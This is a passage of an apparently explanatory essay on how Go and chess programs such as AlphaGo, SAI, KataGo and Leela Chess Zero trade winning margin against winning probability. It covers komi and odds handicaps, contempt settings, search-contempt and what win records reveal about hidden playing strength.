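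Part of AlphaGo's collapse therefore came from its objective, and part from a real weakness in how it estimated its chances.

### Are slack moves free?

Go players disagreed about whether AlphaGo loses anything when it wins by half a point instead of five. The forum user yamiyodare, who opened the discussion of AlphaGo's endgame, only wanted the program to choose the highest-scoring of its winning moves so that people could learn from them. Others replied that nobody was playing for points. Spight then objected that a program that makes smaller plays while ahead risks losing the game, because it may later make an error larger than its remaining lead.

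Another player answered that the program's estimate already takes this risk into account, and to some extent it does. AlphaGo's value network learned from games between imperfect players, who must sometimes have lost small leads. If they lost small leads more often than large ones, the network would rate small leads lower and the program would have a reason to keep its points. Spight replied that the estimate itself has some error.

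A program's estimate of its chance of winning can include only the errors that turn up in the games the estimate is based on. Suppose a program leads by five points and estimates a 99% chance of winning, whether it keeps all five or gives up four. Suppose also that in 3% of such games it has misjudged a group and will lose three points as a result, and that it makes the same misjudgment in every simulation. It would still win those games with a five-point lead, but it would lose them with a one-point lead. Giving up the four points therefore lowers its actual chance of winning by three percentage points, and its estimate includes none of that drop.

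David Wu, who later wrote the Go program KataGo, joined the discussion with Spight under the name lightvector. He agreed that programs were giving up points for no gain in positions they had not fully read out. Zen and other programs had lost games this way when they played at a strong amateur level. They overestimated their position in one part of the board. At first they were far enough ahead to win despite the error, but they then gave away points elsewhere until the error lost them the game.

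Zen did something similar in a game against the South Korean champion Park Junghwan, after it had reached the level of top professionals. According to the professional Kim Jiseok, Zen was ahead by about the value of komi. It gave up part of this lead, apparently through slack moves, and then lost more points because it misjudged some dead stones and had trouble with the scoring rules. The forum's account does not show that Zen would have won if it had kept the points it first gave up, but a larger lead would have better protected it against the later errors.

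Wu nevertheless defended the programmers who left slack moves alone. He argued that a slack move loses a game only if the program is also wrong in thinking it can spare the points. Better judgment prevents those losses and improves the program's play everywhere else. In the programmers' experience, maximizing wins also worked far better than maximizing any version of expected score that anyone had tried.

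This is a good argument about how programmers should spend their time, but it does not show that slack moves are safe. They are safe only if the program already judges the position correctly, and the risk shrinks as its judgment improves. By the time AlphaGo faced the best human players, the risk seems to have been very small. It won all 60 of its online games, and it lost one game to Lee Sedol because it misread a position in the middle of the game, not because it gave away points in the endgame.

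A contributor to Spight's discussion suggested a way to keep most of the benefit of both approaches. The program would still maximize its chance of winning, but it would choose a higher-scoring move if that lowered the chance by no more than, say, 0.01%. The extra margin would help protect against the program's blind spots, which might be worth more than the tiny loss in its estimated chance of winning.

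## The same Go network told to seek points

Comparing a program trained on wins with one trained on points, such as Leela Zero Score, does not isolate the effect of the goal, because the programs also differ in skill. A cleaner test uses the same neural network and the same amount of search, and changes only what the search maximizes. If the network then scores more points, it was already capable of doing so when the search was maximizing its chance of winning.

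### Changing the komi during play

The first method of this kind was dynamic komi, which changes the komi only in a program's simulated games. This strengthens the weak signal that Baudiš had found in lopsided positions. If a program leading by 20 points counts a simulation as a win only when it wins by more than 15, some simulated wins become losses, and a move that loses three points has a visibly lower winning rate. A program far behind gets imaginary bonus points for the same reason.

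Baudiš tested two rules for choosing the adjustment. The first shifts the komi by a fraction of the average score in recent simulations. The fraction is large early in the game and small near the end, when the program's estimates of its winning chances are more reliable. The second is meant to keep the winning rate in a band, for example between 45% and 50%. The komi moves one point against the program when the rate is above the band and one point in its favor when the rate is below it.

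Value networks made this harder, because a network like AlphaGo's learns winning chances for only one komi. Even a difference of one point can matter. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) cites a game that the program DeepZenGo lost to the professional Mi Yuting, played with a komi of 6.5 when its network had learned with 7.5. One of DeepZenGo's programmers then proposed using a komi of 5.5 in the simulated games, so that the errors in the network and the simulations would roughly cancel out.

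Wu and colleagues (a Taiwanese team, not including KataGo's David Wu) gave the network of their program, CGI, 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. They trained it on 30 million of CGI's self-play games, all played to the end. If Black finished seven points ahead on the board, they marked the game as a Black win for every komi below seven and a loss for every komi above it.

During play, CGI leaves the komi unchanged if its chance of winning is between 45% and 55%. Otherwise, it finds the nearest komi that would bring the chance back into that range and shifts the komi part of the way there. Under its formula, the adjustment covers 97% of the distance at the start of the game, half around move 162 and 13% by move 250.

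The table shows how often CGI beat an older version of itself when it gave that version handicap stones. Each figure comes from 250 games at one second per move and has an uncertainty of about four to six percentage points.

| Stones given | Fixed komi | Baudiš's score rule | Baudiš's winning-rate rule | 41-output rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 76.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 58.0% | 46.8% | 57.2% |
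| 3 | 30.4% | 38.0% | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 22.0% | 9.2% | 18.4% |

The gains from the 41-output rule at three and four stones are too large to put down to chance, but those at one and two stones could be luck. The gains are in games won, not points. When CGI was far behind, choosing moves by their estimated chance of winning did not maximize its real chance, because the estimates did not separate good moves from bad ones. It won more often by aiming at an imaginary target close enough to give a clear signal.

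The winning-rate rule had done best in Baudiš's tests but did not help here. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the rule's one-point steps, which are too slow for a value network whose estimates change sharply with the komi.

The 41 outputs also have a weakness, because slack moves in the training games distort the final scores the network learns from. *SAI*, an early paper on the program of that name, points out that learning from final scores relies on players who eventually play perfectly for points. SAI's developers wanted a method that needed only players who try to win.

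### A curve instead of a single chance

SAI's network estimates a whole curve, which gives the chance of winning for any number of bonus points, *b*:

P(*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + *k* + *b*)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, and *k* is the komi, which is positive for White and negative for Black. Their sum is the predicted margin. β controls how steep the curve is. It is low when much can still change and reaches about 10 at the end of a game, when a single point can turn a certain loss into a certain win.

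Setting *b* to zero gives the ordinary chance of winning, and setting it to −10 gives the chance of winning by more than 10 points. Suppose the predicted margin is six points and β is 1. The player then has a 99.8% chance of winning, and one more point raises that by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the player had to win by more than six, the chance would be 50%, and one more point would raise it to 73%.

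The network has to learn both α and β, but each game provides only one result, a win or a loss. For any one komi, many pairs of α and β give the same chance of winning, so the network needs to see positions under different komi. Starting whole games with an extreme komi would produce strange play. SAI's developers solved this by branching:

1. The network plays a full game against itself with a komi close to the fair value.
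2. Each position in the game has a 2% chance of becoming the start of a second game. The komi in the new game cancels out the estimated lead, so that both sides have an even chance.
3. The network trains on both kinds of game. It adjusts its curves so that their value at the komi actually used predicts who won.

A player who was 12 points ahead in the original game must finish more than 12 points ahead to win the new one, so points that did not matter before now do. The network never trains on a score. On a 7×7 board, it still learned to estimate the score to within about half a point in finished and nearly finished positions, which the developers could not achieve without branching. A network can therefore learn a great deal about points from wins and losses alone, provided that the margin needed to win varies.

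### Telling the search which points count

During play, two settings called λ and μ change SAI's goal without changing its network. Both lie between 0 and 1, and μ is never larger than λ. Each setting corresponds to a number of bonus points, which is negative when the program is ahead. For a setting θ, the program finds the number *b*(θ) that moves its chance of winning in the current position a fraction θ of the way towards 50%:

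P(*b*(θ)) = θ × 0.5 + (1 − θ) × P(0)

The search then rates each future position by its average chance of winning over the range from *b*(μ) to *b*(λ):

value = (1 / (*b*(λ) − *b*(μ))) × ∫ P(*b*) d*b*

If λ and μ are equal, the value is the chance of winning at a single number of bonus points. When both are 0, SAI plays only to win. When both are 1, it plays as if the current position were even, so it tries to gain every point it can. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, it averages the chance of winning over the range from the real komi to the one that would make the game even, which keeps some weight on winning by any margin.

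In the example with a predicted margin of six points, setting λ to 0.5 gives a penalty of 4.9 points. That penalty moves the win probability only halfway to 50% but uses up more than four fifths of the lead, because the probability curve is so flat where the program is nearly certain to win. Even a moderate λ can therefore direct the search to most of the points that would otherwise not affect it.

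The range stays fixed throughout each search. If the program recalculated it for every future position, a line of play containing a blunder would receive new bonus points, which would partly hide the blunder.

SAI's developers mostly kept μ at 0 and λ at 0 or 0.1 during self-play training, because high values made SAI weaker. The networks in the following experiment had therefore learned almost entirely by playing to win, and sought points only when the developers changed these settings for the test games.

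### The points the network had been leaving

The 9×9 experiment in *SAI* used three strong networks from different stages of training. Each played against itself and against three weaker networks, with 400 games per setting, split evenly between Black and White. The weakest opponent was better than a strong amateur, though not at professional level. Every player searched 1,000 positions per move, and only the strong network's goal changed.

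Many games ended in resignation, so the developers used SAI's search to estimate the final scores. An expert player checked this method on 20 games. The averages include only games that the strong network won. The table shows that network's results as White against the weakest opponent, including results for a version that seeks points only when its estimated chance of winning is above 50%.

| λ | μ | When it seeks points | Games won | Average winning margin |
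|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | always | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | only when ahead | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0 | always | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| 1 | 0 | only when ahead | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | always | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | only when ahead | 90.7% | 36.2 |
| 1 | 1 | always | 80.8% | 31.2 |

With λ at 1 and μ at 0, the average winning margin more than doubled, while the winning rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The network could have been taking about nine more points per game at almost no risk, which is direct evidence that its usual margin understated what it could do.

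Setting both parameters to 1 added 23.7 points to the margin, but the network then lost about one game in five, compared with one in 36 before. The paper describes the loss of strength for White against this opponent as very small, which is true only of the milder settings.

The averages leave out lost games, so part of this gain could come from losing games that would otherwise have been close wins. That cannot explain all of it. White can lose by at most 73.5 points on a 9×9 board, and even if every loss had been that large, the average over all games would have been about 11 points, still higher than the original 7.5.

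When the networks played only to win, they also won 97.2% of their games as Black, but their average winning margin was 17.4 points, more than twice their margin as White. The paper does not explain the difference. Anyone who judged the networks by their margins would have rated them much more highly as Black than as White, even though they won equally often against the same opponent.

### The price against an equal

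Seeking points cost far more against an equally strong opponent. With both settings at 1, the winning rate against the same network playing only to win fell from 69.2% to 43.8% as White, and from 30.0% to 0.5% as Black. (White does better in these games because the usual komi of 7.5 is slightly too generous by SAI's own estimate.)

The developers had expected a program that seeks points to take unnecessary risks when ahead. They had also expected that, when behind, it would get imaginary bonus points and play as if the game were level, when it needs to catch up. The results suggest that the second problem caused most of the drop in Black's win rate. With λ at 1 and μ at 0.5, Black won less than 1% of its games when it always sought points. When it sought points only if its estimated chance of winning was above 50%, it won 26.8%, close to its original 30.0%.

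At that setting, the same change raised both the winning rate and the margin against the weakest opponent. A program that plays normally until it is ahead probably takes the lead more often, which gives it more chances to extend that lead.

Seeking points still lowered White's winning rate against an equally strong opponent. The published version of the experiment in *SAI* reports that the mildest setting, switched on above 50%, nearly doubled White's average winning margin from 8.9 to 17.5 points but cut its winning rate from 69.2% to 64.2%. Raising the threshold to 70% gave a margin of 16.5 points and a winning rate of 66.2%, which was not significantly below the original 69.2%. As in McMillen's Capture the Flag games, seeking extra points sacrificed the fewest wins when the opponent was easy to beat.

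A separate comparison shows that margins can mislead when two programs have different goals. A strong Leela Zero network won all 200 games it played as White against SAI's weakest opponent. One of the strong SAI networks, with λ at 1 and μ at 0, won 194 of 200. Two strong amateurs then scored 20 games from each set without knowing which program had played them.

Leela Zero had won its games by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no slack or mistaken moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 games and 18 of SAI's. But when the two programs played each other, with SAI still seeking points, Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games. Ranking them by their margins against a common opponent would have put the weaker program first.

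### Why handicaps give a smaller number

Changing the komi for the whole game provides another way to measure the hidden strength. Both players know the new komi, and the strong network only has to win under it. This raises the pass mark without asking the network to seek points for their own sake. Against the weakest opponent, the strong networks won as follows:

| Points given to the opponent | Strong network as White | Strong network as Black | Both colors |
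|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 96.5% | 71.3% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 50.0% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 15.3% | 17.5% | 16.4% |

White could give up four points with no visible effect on its winning rate, so its 97% winning rate in the even games understated its strength by at least that much. Averaged over both colors, the strong networks would win half their games with a handicap of about 6.6 points. But when they played for points as White, they could win by an average of 31. The developers do not explain the difference.

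Part of the difference between the two measures is probably statistical. The handicap curve shows how large a margin the network can reach in half its games, while the other measure is an average over games it won. Capturing one large group can decide who owns much of a 9×9 board, and a few such games can raise the average a lot without changing the margin the network reaches in half its games.

The opponent's goal probably matters too. In an even game, an opponent that is eight points behind may lose more points by taking risks to win. If it is given an eight-point head start, those same eight points decide the game, so it defends them. A large margin therefore partly reflects how many points a losing opponent gives up when it plays only to win.

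The strong networks' results as Black fit this explanation. They won even games by an average of 17.4 points without seeking extra points, but won only 17.5% of games in which they had to overcome an eight-point handicap. These results are not conclusive, because a few enormous wins could produce the same pattern. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the developers changed only the strong network's goal. Games in which the weaker network also played for points would help distinguish them.

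Both figures depend on what the opponent is trying to do, so neither is the network's true strength in points. The handicap is the better guide to how many points the network can take from an opponent who defends them, while the margin shows how many it can take from one who cares only about winning.

Handicap stones are a much coarser measure than komi on a small board. The strong networks and the weakest opponent were about evenly matched when White received only half a point of komi. When the opponent also got a second stone at the start, White needed 10.5 points of komi to make the game even again, so that stone was worth about 10 points.

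The developers also tested whether seeking points could help a network recover from a severe handicap. With two stones against them and six bonus points in return, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of their games. Setting λ to 0.5 raised their win rates to 12.0% and 22.5%, but made no noticeable difference to the third network. The effects were inconsistent in three less extreme situations. Treating a lopsided game as closer than it is can help a program that is behind, as it did for CGI, but it does not do so reliably.

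### Handicap games against people

In May 2019, SAI played five 9×9 games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur whose rating was close to professional level. SAI played only to win, and after each victory it gave Oh two more points. It won the even game by just 2.5 points. It then won when giving two points and again when giving four, lost when giving six as White, and won by 1.5 points when giving six as Black.

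The first result alone would have suggested a close contest. According to the developers' analysis, SAI had begun to play slack moves at move 20 of that game, and the later games confirmed that it was stronger than that result suggested, though not exactly by how much. SAI won one of its two games at six points, but its analysis found that Oh had missed a winning sequence in that game. SAI also won all three even games against the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo that month, but those games did not test how much of a handicap it could give him.

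Lee Sedol ended his career in December 2019 with three games on the full-size board against HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN. Lee received two stones in the first game and won after HanDol misread a fight. He lost the second game, which was even, and the third, in which he again received two stones. Each side won one of the two-stone games, so the match is only weak evidence of the size of the gap in strength, and Lee's win reflects HanDol's blind spot as much as the value of the stones.

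### KataGo's combined goal

KataGo builds a preference for points into both its training and its play. David Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that he did this to make the program more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with handicaps. If the final margin is *x*, the search maximizes the average of

*u*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*w*)

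The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is the score utility, where *w* is the width of the board and *c* sets how much points matter. Wu set *c* to 0.5 at first and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. Before each search, KataGo sets *x*₀ to the score its network predicts for the current position.

The arctangent is another S-shaped curve, so the score utility can never exceed *c*. Without this cap, a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a real risk of defeat, as it did in the old programs that maximized territory. On a full-size board with *c* at 0.4, ten extra points are worth about as much as a six-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning, and no number of extra points can be worth more than a 20-point increase in that chance.

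If the curve stayed centered at zero, a program that led by 40 points would again have little reason to gain one more, because the curve is nearly flat that far from its center. Re-centering the curve on the predicted score puts its steep part around that score. One extra point is then worth up to about 0.7 percentage points of winning chance, more than five times as much as at a 40-point lead without re-centering. This is a much stronger preference than the 0.01% tie-breaking rule suggested in Spight's discussion.

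KataGo also trains on a wide range of targets. Its komi is usually close to seven points but varies much more in 5% of games, and another 5% are handicap games. Unlike AlphaZero, it plays lost games to the end instead of resigning, partly because it can still learn from the score when the winner is already clear.

Information about the score helped KataGo learn. When Wu trained a version that did not predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, it was 190 Elo points weaker after about two days. According to Wu, a network trained only on wins and losses has to infer which part of the board it misjudged. This test measured the effect of predicting the score, so it does not show whether the score utility, which rewards a higher score, makes KataGo stronger or weaker.

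As of May 2024, the defaults in KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, split the score utility into a fixed part with a weight of 0.10 and a re-centered part with a weight of 0.30. The second part is now centered 20% of the way from the predicted score back towards zero, which puts slightly more emphasis on the line between winning and losing. In handicap games, KataGo also treats the side giving the handicap as stronger and adjusts its estimates to play more safely or more aggressively. According to the file, this greatly improves its handicap play.

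Even with these changes, KataGo's games can understate its ability. By default, it uses only 40% of its normal search when it is winning by a wide enough margin, so that people wait less for its moves. The settings file recommends turning this reduction off for controlled matches. A test that changed only the score utility would still measure KataGo's winning play with the reduced search.

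## Chess engines that start without a piece

A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a player who checkmates with most of their pieces left scores the same as one who wins by a single pawn. A chess result therefore carries less information than a Go score. Results between the strongest chess programs, usually called engines, carry very little information because most of their games are draws.

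*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications* (2026) puts the draw rate at about 65–75% among elite human players and 95% among top engines. When AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself both chess and Go, played chess against itself at one minute per move, 98% of the games were draws, according to *Fairer Chess* (2021). (That paper gives the number of games as 10,000, but the original study, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), used 1,000 at that speed.)

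Professionals draw some games by choice, since they often prefer safety to winning chances. They seem to draw less in events such as the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win is worth much more than a draw. With engines the problem is more basic, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play. Once two engines are both good enough not to lose, further improvement can't change their results against each other. A draw shows that an engine could hold that position against that opponent, but not how much worse a position it could have held.

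### Lopsided openings

The blog post *Season 8 superfinal, games 91-100* (2015) reports that Komodo beat Stockfish by nine wins to two, with 89 draws, in the 2015 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main engine tournament. TCEC's FAQ explains that a 100-game final with 95 draws might be decided by three wins to two, which could easily be luck. TCEC therefore starts games from openings that favor one side, and each engine plays every opening once as White and once as Black.

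According to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025), most of the 50 openings for the 2025 final had an engine evaluation between 0.90 and 1.10, on the edge between a win and a draw. An evaluation of +1.00 means White has a 50% chance of winning.

The bell curve shows why this helps. If the advantage an engine builds up over a game follows a bell curve, and it needs an advantage of two standard deviations to win, two equal engines would draw 95% of their games from a level start. An engine that is better by a fifth of a standard deviation would win 3.6% of its games and lose 1.4%. Over 100 games it would finish about two wins ahead, which is no more than the typical effect of luck.

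If every opening gives White an advantage of two standard deviations, the better engine wins 58% of its games as White, and the other engine wins 42% of its games as White. Over 100 games, the better engine finishes about eight wins ahead, which is 1.6 times the lead that luck alone would typically produce. A match from level positions would need about two and a half times as many games to provide equally strong evidence.

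These are some of the finals that Stockfish won, from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*:

| Final | Runner-up | Stockfish wins | Draws | Runner-up wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 14, 2018–19 | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| Season 20, 2020–21 | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| Season 25, 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| Season 29, 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

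Draws became less common even though the engines improved, so the openings are probably responsible. But a decisive game does not always show which engine is stronger. *Fairer Chess* examined two finals in which White won all 49 decisive games. If each engine wins an opening as White, the pair of games shows only that the opening was too lopsided. The useful pairs are those in which one engine wins as White and draws as Black.

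The 2020–21 final shows how long a difference between engines can stay hidden. Sadler reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that the engines had five wins each after 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 games and lost three.

### An opponent as good as the engine

Lopsided openings separate engines that are close in strength. The traditional way to measure how far an engine is ahead of people is to play at odds, where the engine starts without one of its pieces. Odds shift the threshold between winning and losing, like the extra komi in SAI's handicap games. But ordinary engines play badly at odds, for a reason unrelated to valuing a narrow win as much as a large one.

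A standard engine searches for its opponent's replies as skillfully as it searches for its own moves, so in effect it assumes an opponent as good as itself. If it starts without a knight, it finds a good reply to everything it might try, and every move looks close to lost. Its win-probability estimates then barely differ between moves, as in the hopeless Go positions where programs played poorly. The differences that remain show which move would last longest against another engine, but the engine needs the move that a person is most likely to answer badly.

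An engine that evaluates its position as lost therefore gains little, by its own estimate, from making the game difficult for its opponent. It may exchange pieces, for example, which simplifies the game for the player with the extra one. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tests odds-playing programs, thinks this is a mistake against any opponent. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), he argues that it is better to be behind nine to eight than five to four.

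The objective of an engine that starts without a piece is still to win, but it calculates its chance of beating an opponent stronger than the one it is playing. AlphaGo made the opposite error when it was losing to Lee Sedol, playing threats that only a much weaker player would have missed.

### Contempt

Programmers first changed the assumption through a setting called contempt. The network in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a feature that adjusts these estimates for the players' rating difference. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* compares using it to telling Leela that its opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the moves with the best winning chances.

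Contempt changes how Leela values positions, but it does not weaken the search or change which moves the network suggests. Leela still finds tactical replies for the opponent that a player of the stated rating would miss.

The project opened a public bot, LeelaKnightOdds, on the website Lichess in November 2023. About three months later, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the bot performed at around 2630 on the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, in rapid games and 2700 in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Both ratings are grandmaster level. In 180 games of bullet, which is faster still, it won 178 and drew two. The estimates are rough because few of its opponents were rated above 2500.

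This version played worse as more pieces were missing, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board. Sadler's *GM David Navara* (2024) describes a ten-game match in March 2024 that the bot lost 7–3 to Navara, a grandmaster who had played through more than 250 of its games and chosen solid openings. His five rules included exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position quiet. He won the first two games so easily that he shortened the time limit to give Leela a better chance, and both of his losses came after that.

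### Networks trained for odds

The developers next trained new networks, starting from an existing strong one, by having Leela play without a piece against a second network that imitated human players. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they used between 100,000 and 500,000 games per network and that this produced much stronger play than contempt alone. Because the two sides never swapped roles, the network learned to play one color at odds and to expect human moves from the other.

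*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. The best earlier result against grandmasters under those conditions was the engine Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses across three matches.

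### Search-contempt

A third change removed the perfect opponent from the search itself. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, modifies Monte Carlo tree search as follows:

1. On its own turns, the engine searches as usual.
2. On the opponent's turns, it also searches as usual until it has visited the position a set number of times, *N*.
3. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received.
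4. On later visits, it picks the opponent's reply at random according to those shares, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

If a reply had *n* of the first *N* visits, the search therefore picks it with probability *n*/*N* from then on.

For example, suppose *N* is 10 and the opponent can make a tempting capture or a quiet defensive move. The capture gets seven of the first ten visits and the defense gets three. A deeper search then finds that the capture loses and the defense wins. Standard search would send nearly all later visits to the defense, and the engine would rate its own position as lost. Search-contempt keeps following the capture 70% of the time, so it gives the engine about a 70% chance of winning. It also keeps improving the engine's own play after the capture.

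Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. A node is one position in the search.

| Nodes searched per move | Standard search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With standard search, Leela won more often as the search grew from 100 to 800 nodes, but its win rate had fallen by ten percentage points at 20,000. The larger search finds the replies that defeat Leela's traps, so Leela stops setting them. With search-contempt, more search always helped. Leela did slightly better with search-contempt at 100 nodes than with standard search at 800.

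Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games, so the uncertainty in these figures is unknown. The drop at 20,000 nodes is believable, though, because the bots' operators had found the same problem and limited standard search to about 800 nodes at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. The gap between the two methods at 20,000 nodes is also too large to be luck in a match of any reasonable length. Against people online, search-contempt added about 150 Elo points.

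More computation can therefore lower a measured result when a system is solving the wrong problem. An evaluator who had only the standard-search column would wrongly conclude that Leela peaks at a win rate of about 35% and that further search is harmful. Capability can't fall as the budget grows, since a system allowed 20,000 nodes could stop at 800. A falling curve is a sign that something other than ability is limiting the score, including when language models are given larger token budgets.

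Search-contempt can make an engine play worse against strong opponents. In one of Joshi's games, Leela played itself with *N* set to 5 and chose a pawn move because, after five visits, the resulting position looked slightly favorable. The position was close to lost, and an opponent that searched further would have punished the move.

The same experiments show that assuming a strong opponent contributes to draws. Joshi had Leela play itself in 100 ordinary games at each of several settings. With standard search, it played about one decisive game for every 20 draws. With *N* between 5 and 8, decisive games were about as common as draws, and with *N* at 1 they were more than two and a half times as common as draws. The quality of play fell as decisive games became more common.

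### Matches against people

By 2025 the bots combined contempt, odds networks and search-contempt. The table lists the main matches, including the two already described. Time limits are in minutes, plus seconds added per move.

| Opponent | Odds given by Leela | Time limit | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
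| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Jerusalem chess club, November 2025 | rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | queen for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, lost 14–2 to the bot at knight odds. That score corresponds to a rating gap of about 340 points in the bot's favor, even without the knight. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Nakamura had not prepared openings, and he resigned some games early because he mainly wanted a second win. Kaufman thinks 13–3 might have been a fairer score. Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook and was surprised to lose that match too. He drew a bullet match at queen odds.

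The Jerusalem event was a stricter test, with long games and prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five of 31 games at rook odds. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, that score gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, the rating at which a player would be expected to achieve it. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Lichess with Stockfish, while some players lost with 90–92%.

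Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a series of 30 consecutive blitz games in the queen-for-knight challenge. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, after which Kaufman allowed one extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong won the prize by scoring 20–14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32. Kaufman then announced a similar challenge with both of Leela's knights missing. One strong blitz player had already beaten the bot convincingly in test games at those odds.

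### Draws that Leela did not need to accept

At rook odds, Leela often let players draw early by repeating moves, because its settings assumed every opponent was strong enough to score 50% at the odds given. If the opening went well for the human, Leela estimated its own expected score below 50%, so it preferred a draw. Against a weaker player, it could probably have kept playing and won. One amateur on Kaufman's forum closed the position, moved the king back and forth, and drew five of 14 games, losing the other nine.

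Leela performed better against the titled players in Jerusalem, at 2417, than in the event as a whole. The developers say this is because weaker players accept the early draws while stronger ones play on. The Jerusalem results don't really support this explanation. Leela drew five of 17 games against the titled players and three of 14 against the others, so the stronger group drew slightly more often. With so few games, the difference in performance could be luck.

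Contempt replaced the engine's model of an opponent that was too strong with a model of one at a fixed strength, which still doesn't match most of the people who play the bot.

### How far the results carry

A player with an extra rook wins with correct play, so Leela's victories depend on human mistakes. The handicap it can overcome therefore depends partly on the opponent, including how they prepare. Navara's preparation is one example, and Xiong said practice against the queen-odds bot had helped him.

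The time limit matters even more. Against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, the rook-odds bot had a performance rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem. The opponents were different, but most of the gap of nearly 600 points comes from people playing better with more time. The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected to the queen-for-knight challenge because people blunder so easily in blitz. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) accepted that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits, but said it was hard to persuade titled players to play long games for small prizes. Kaufman tunes and runs the bots whose results he reports, although the games are public on Lichess.

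### Hidden ability or new training

Leela's improvement at odds play came partly from ability it already had and partly from ability the developers added. Contempt, which required no training, let networks built for ordinary chess play knight odds at around grandmaster level, so those networks already had much of the necessary skill.

The odds networks learned from new games. Leela scored 30% against Navara before this training and 83% against Lenderman after it, even though Lenderman had more time. The opponents and their preparation differed, so the two matches don't measure the effect of training precisely. The training was small compared with AlphaZero's, which used 44 million games, about 90 times as many as the largest odds training run. Kaufman expects that training an odds network from scratch would take millions of games, so most of the chess knowledge in the new networks came from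 the old ones. Still, a retrained network is a different system, so its results show what the developers could make from the original with modest effort rather than what the original could already do.

Search-contempt gives the clearest evidence of hidden ability because it changes how the engine uses a network without retraining it. In Jerusalem, the rook-odds bot was still using a year-old network, and the developers credited its recent progress to better search. That network could already support stronger play than the standard search had produced.

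The gains from the new search and from the odds networks are hard to separate completely. Search-contempt freezes replies that the network suggests, and the odds networks have learned which replies people tend to choose. The new search may therefore help more with an odds network than with an ordinary one. Testing both kinds of network with both kinds of search would show how much more. The queen-for-knight bot is a partial check, since it had no network trained for its own handicap. It used one trained for rook odds and still beat nearly every grandmaster who played it.

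## What a record of wins says about strength

Komi and piece odds make winning harder, so they give an evaluator some losses to count. Often, though, there are hardly any losses, and the evaluator has to work out how much strength a long run of wins or a model's near-perfect test score implies.

### The Elo formula and an undefeated record

The Elo formula gives the share of points a player should score against an opponent rated *D* points lower:

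share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

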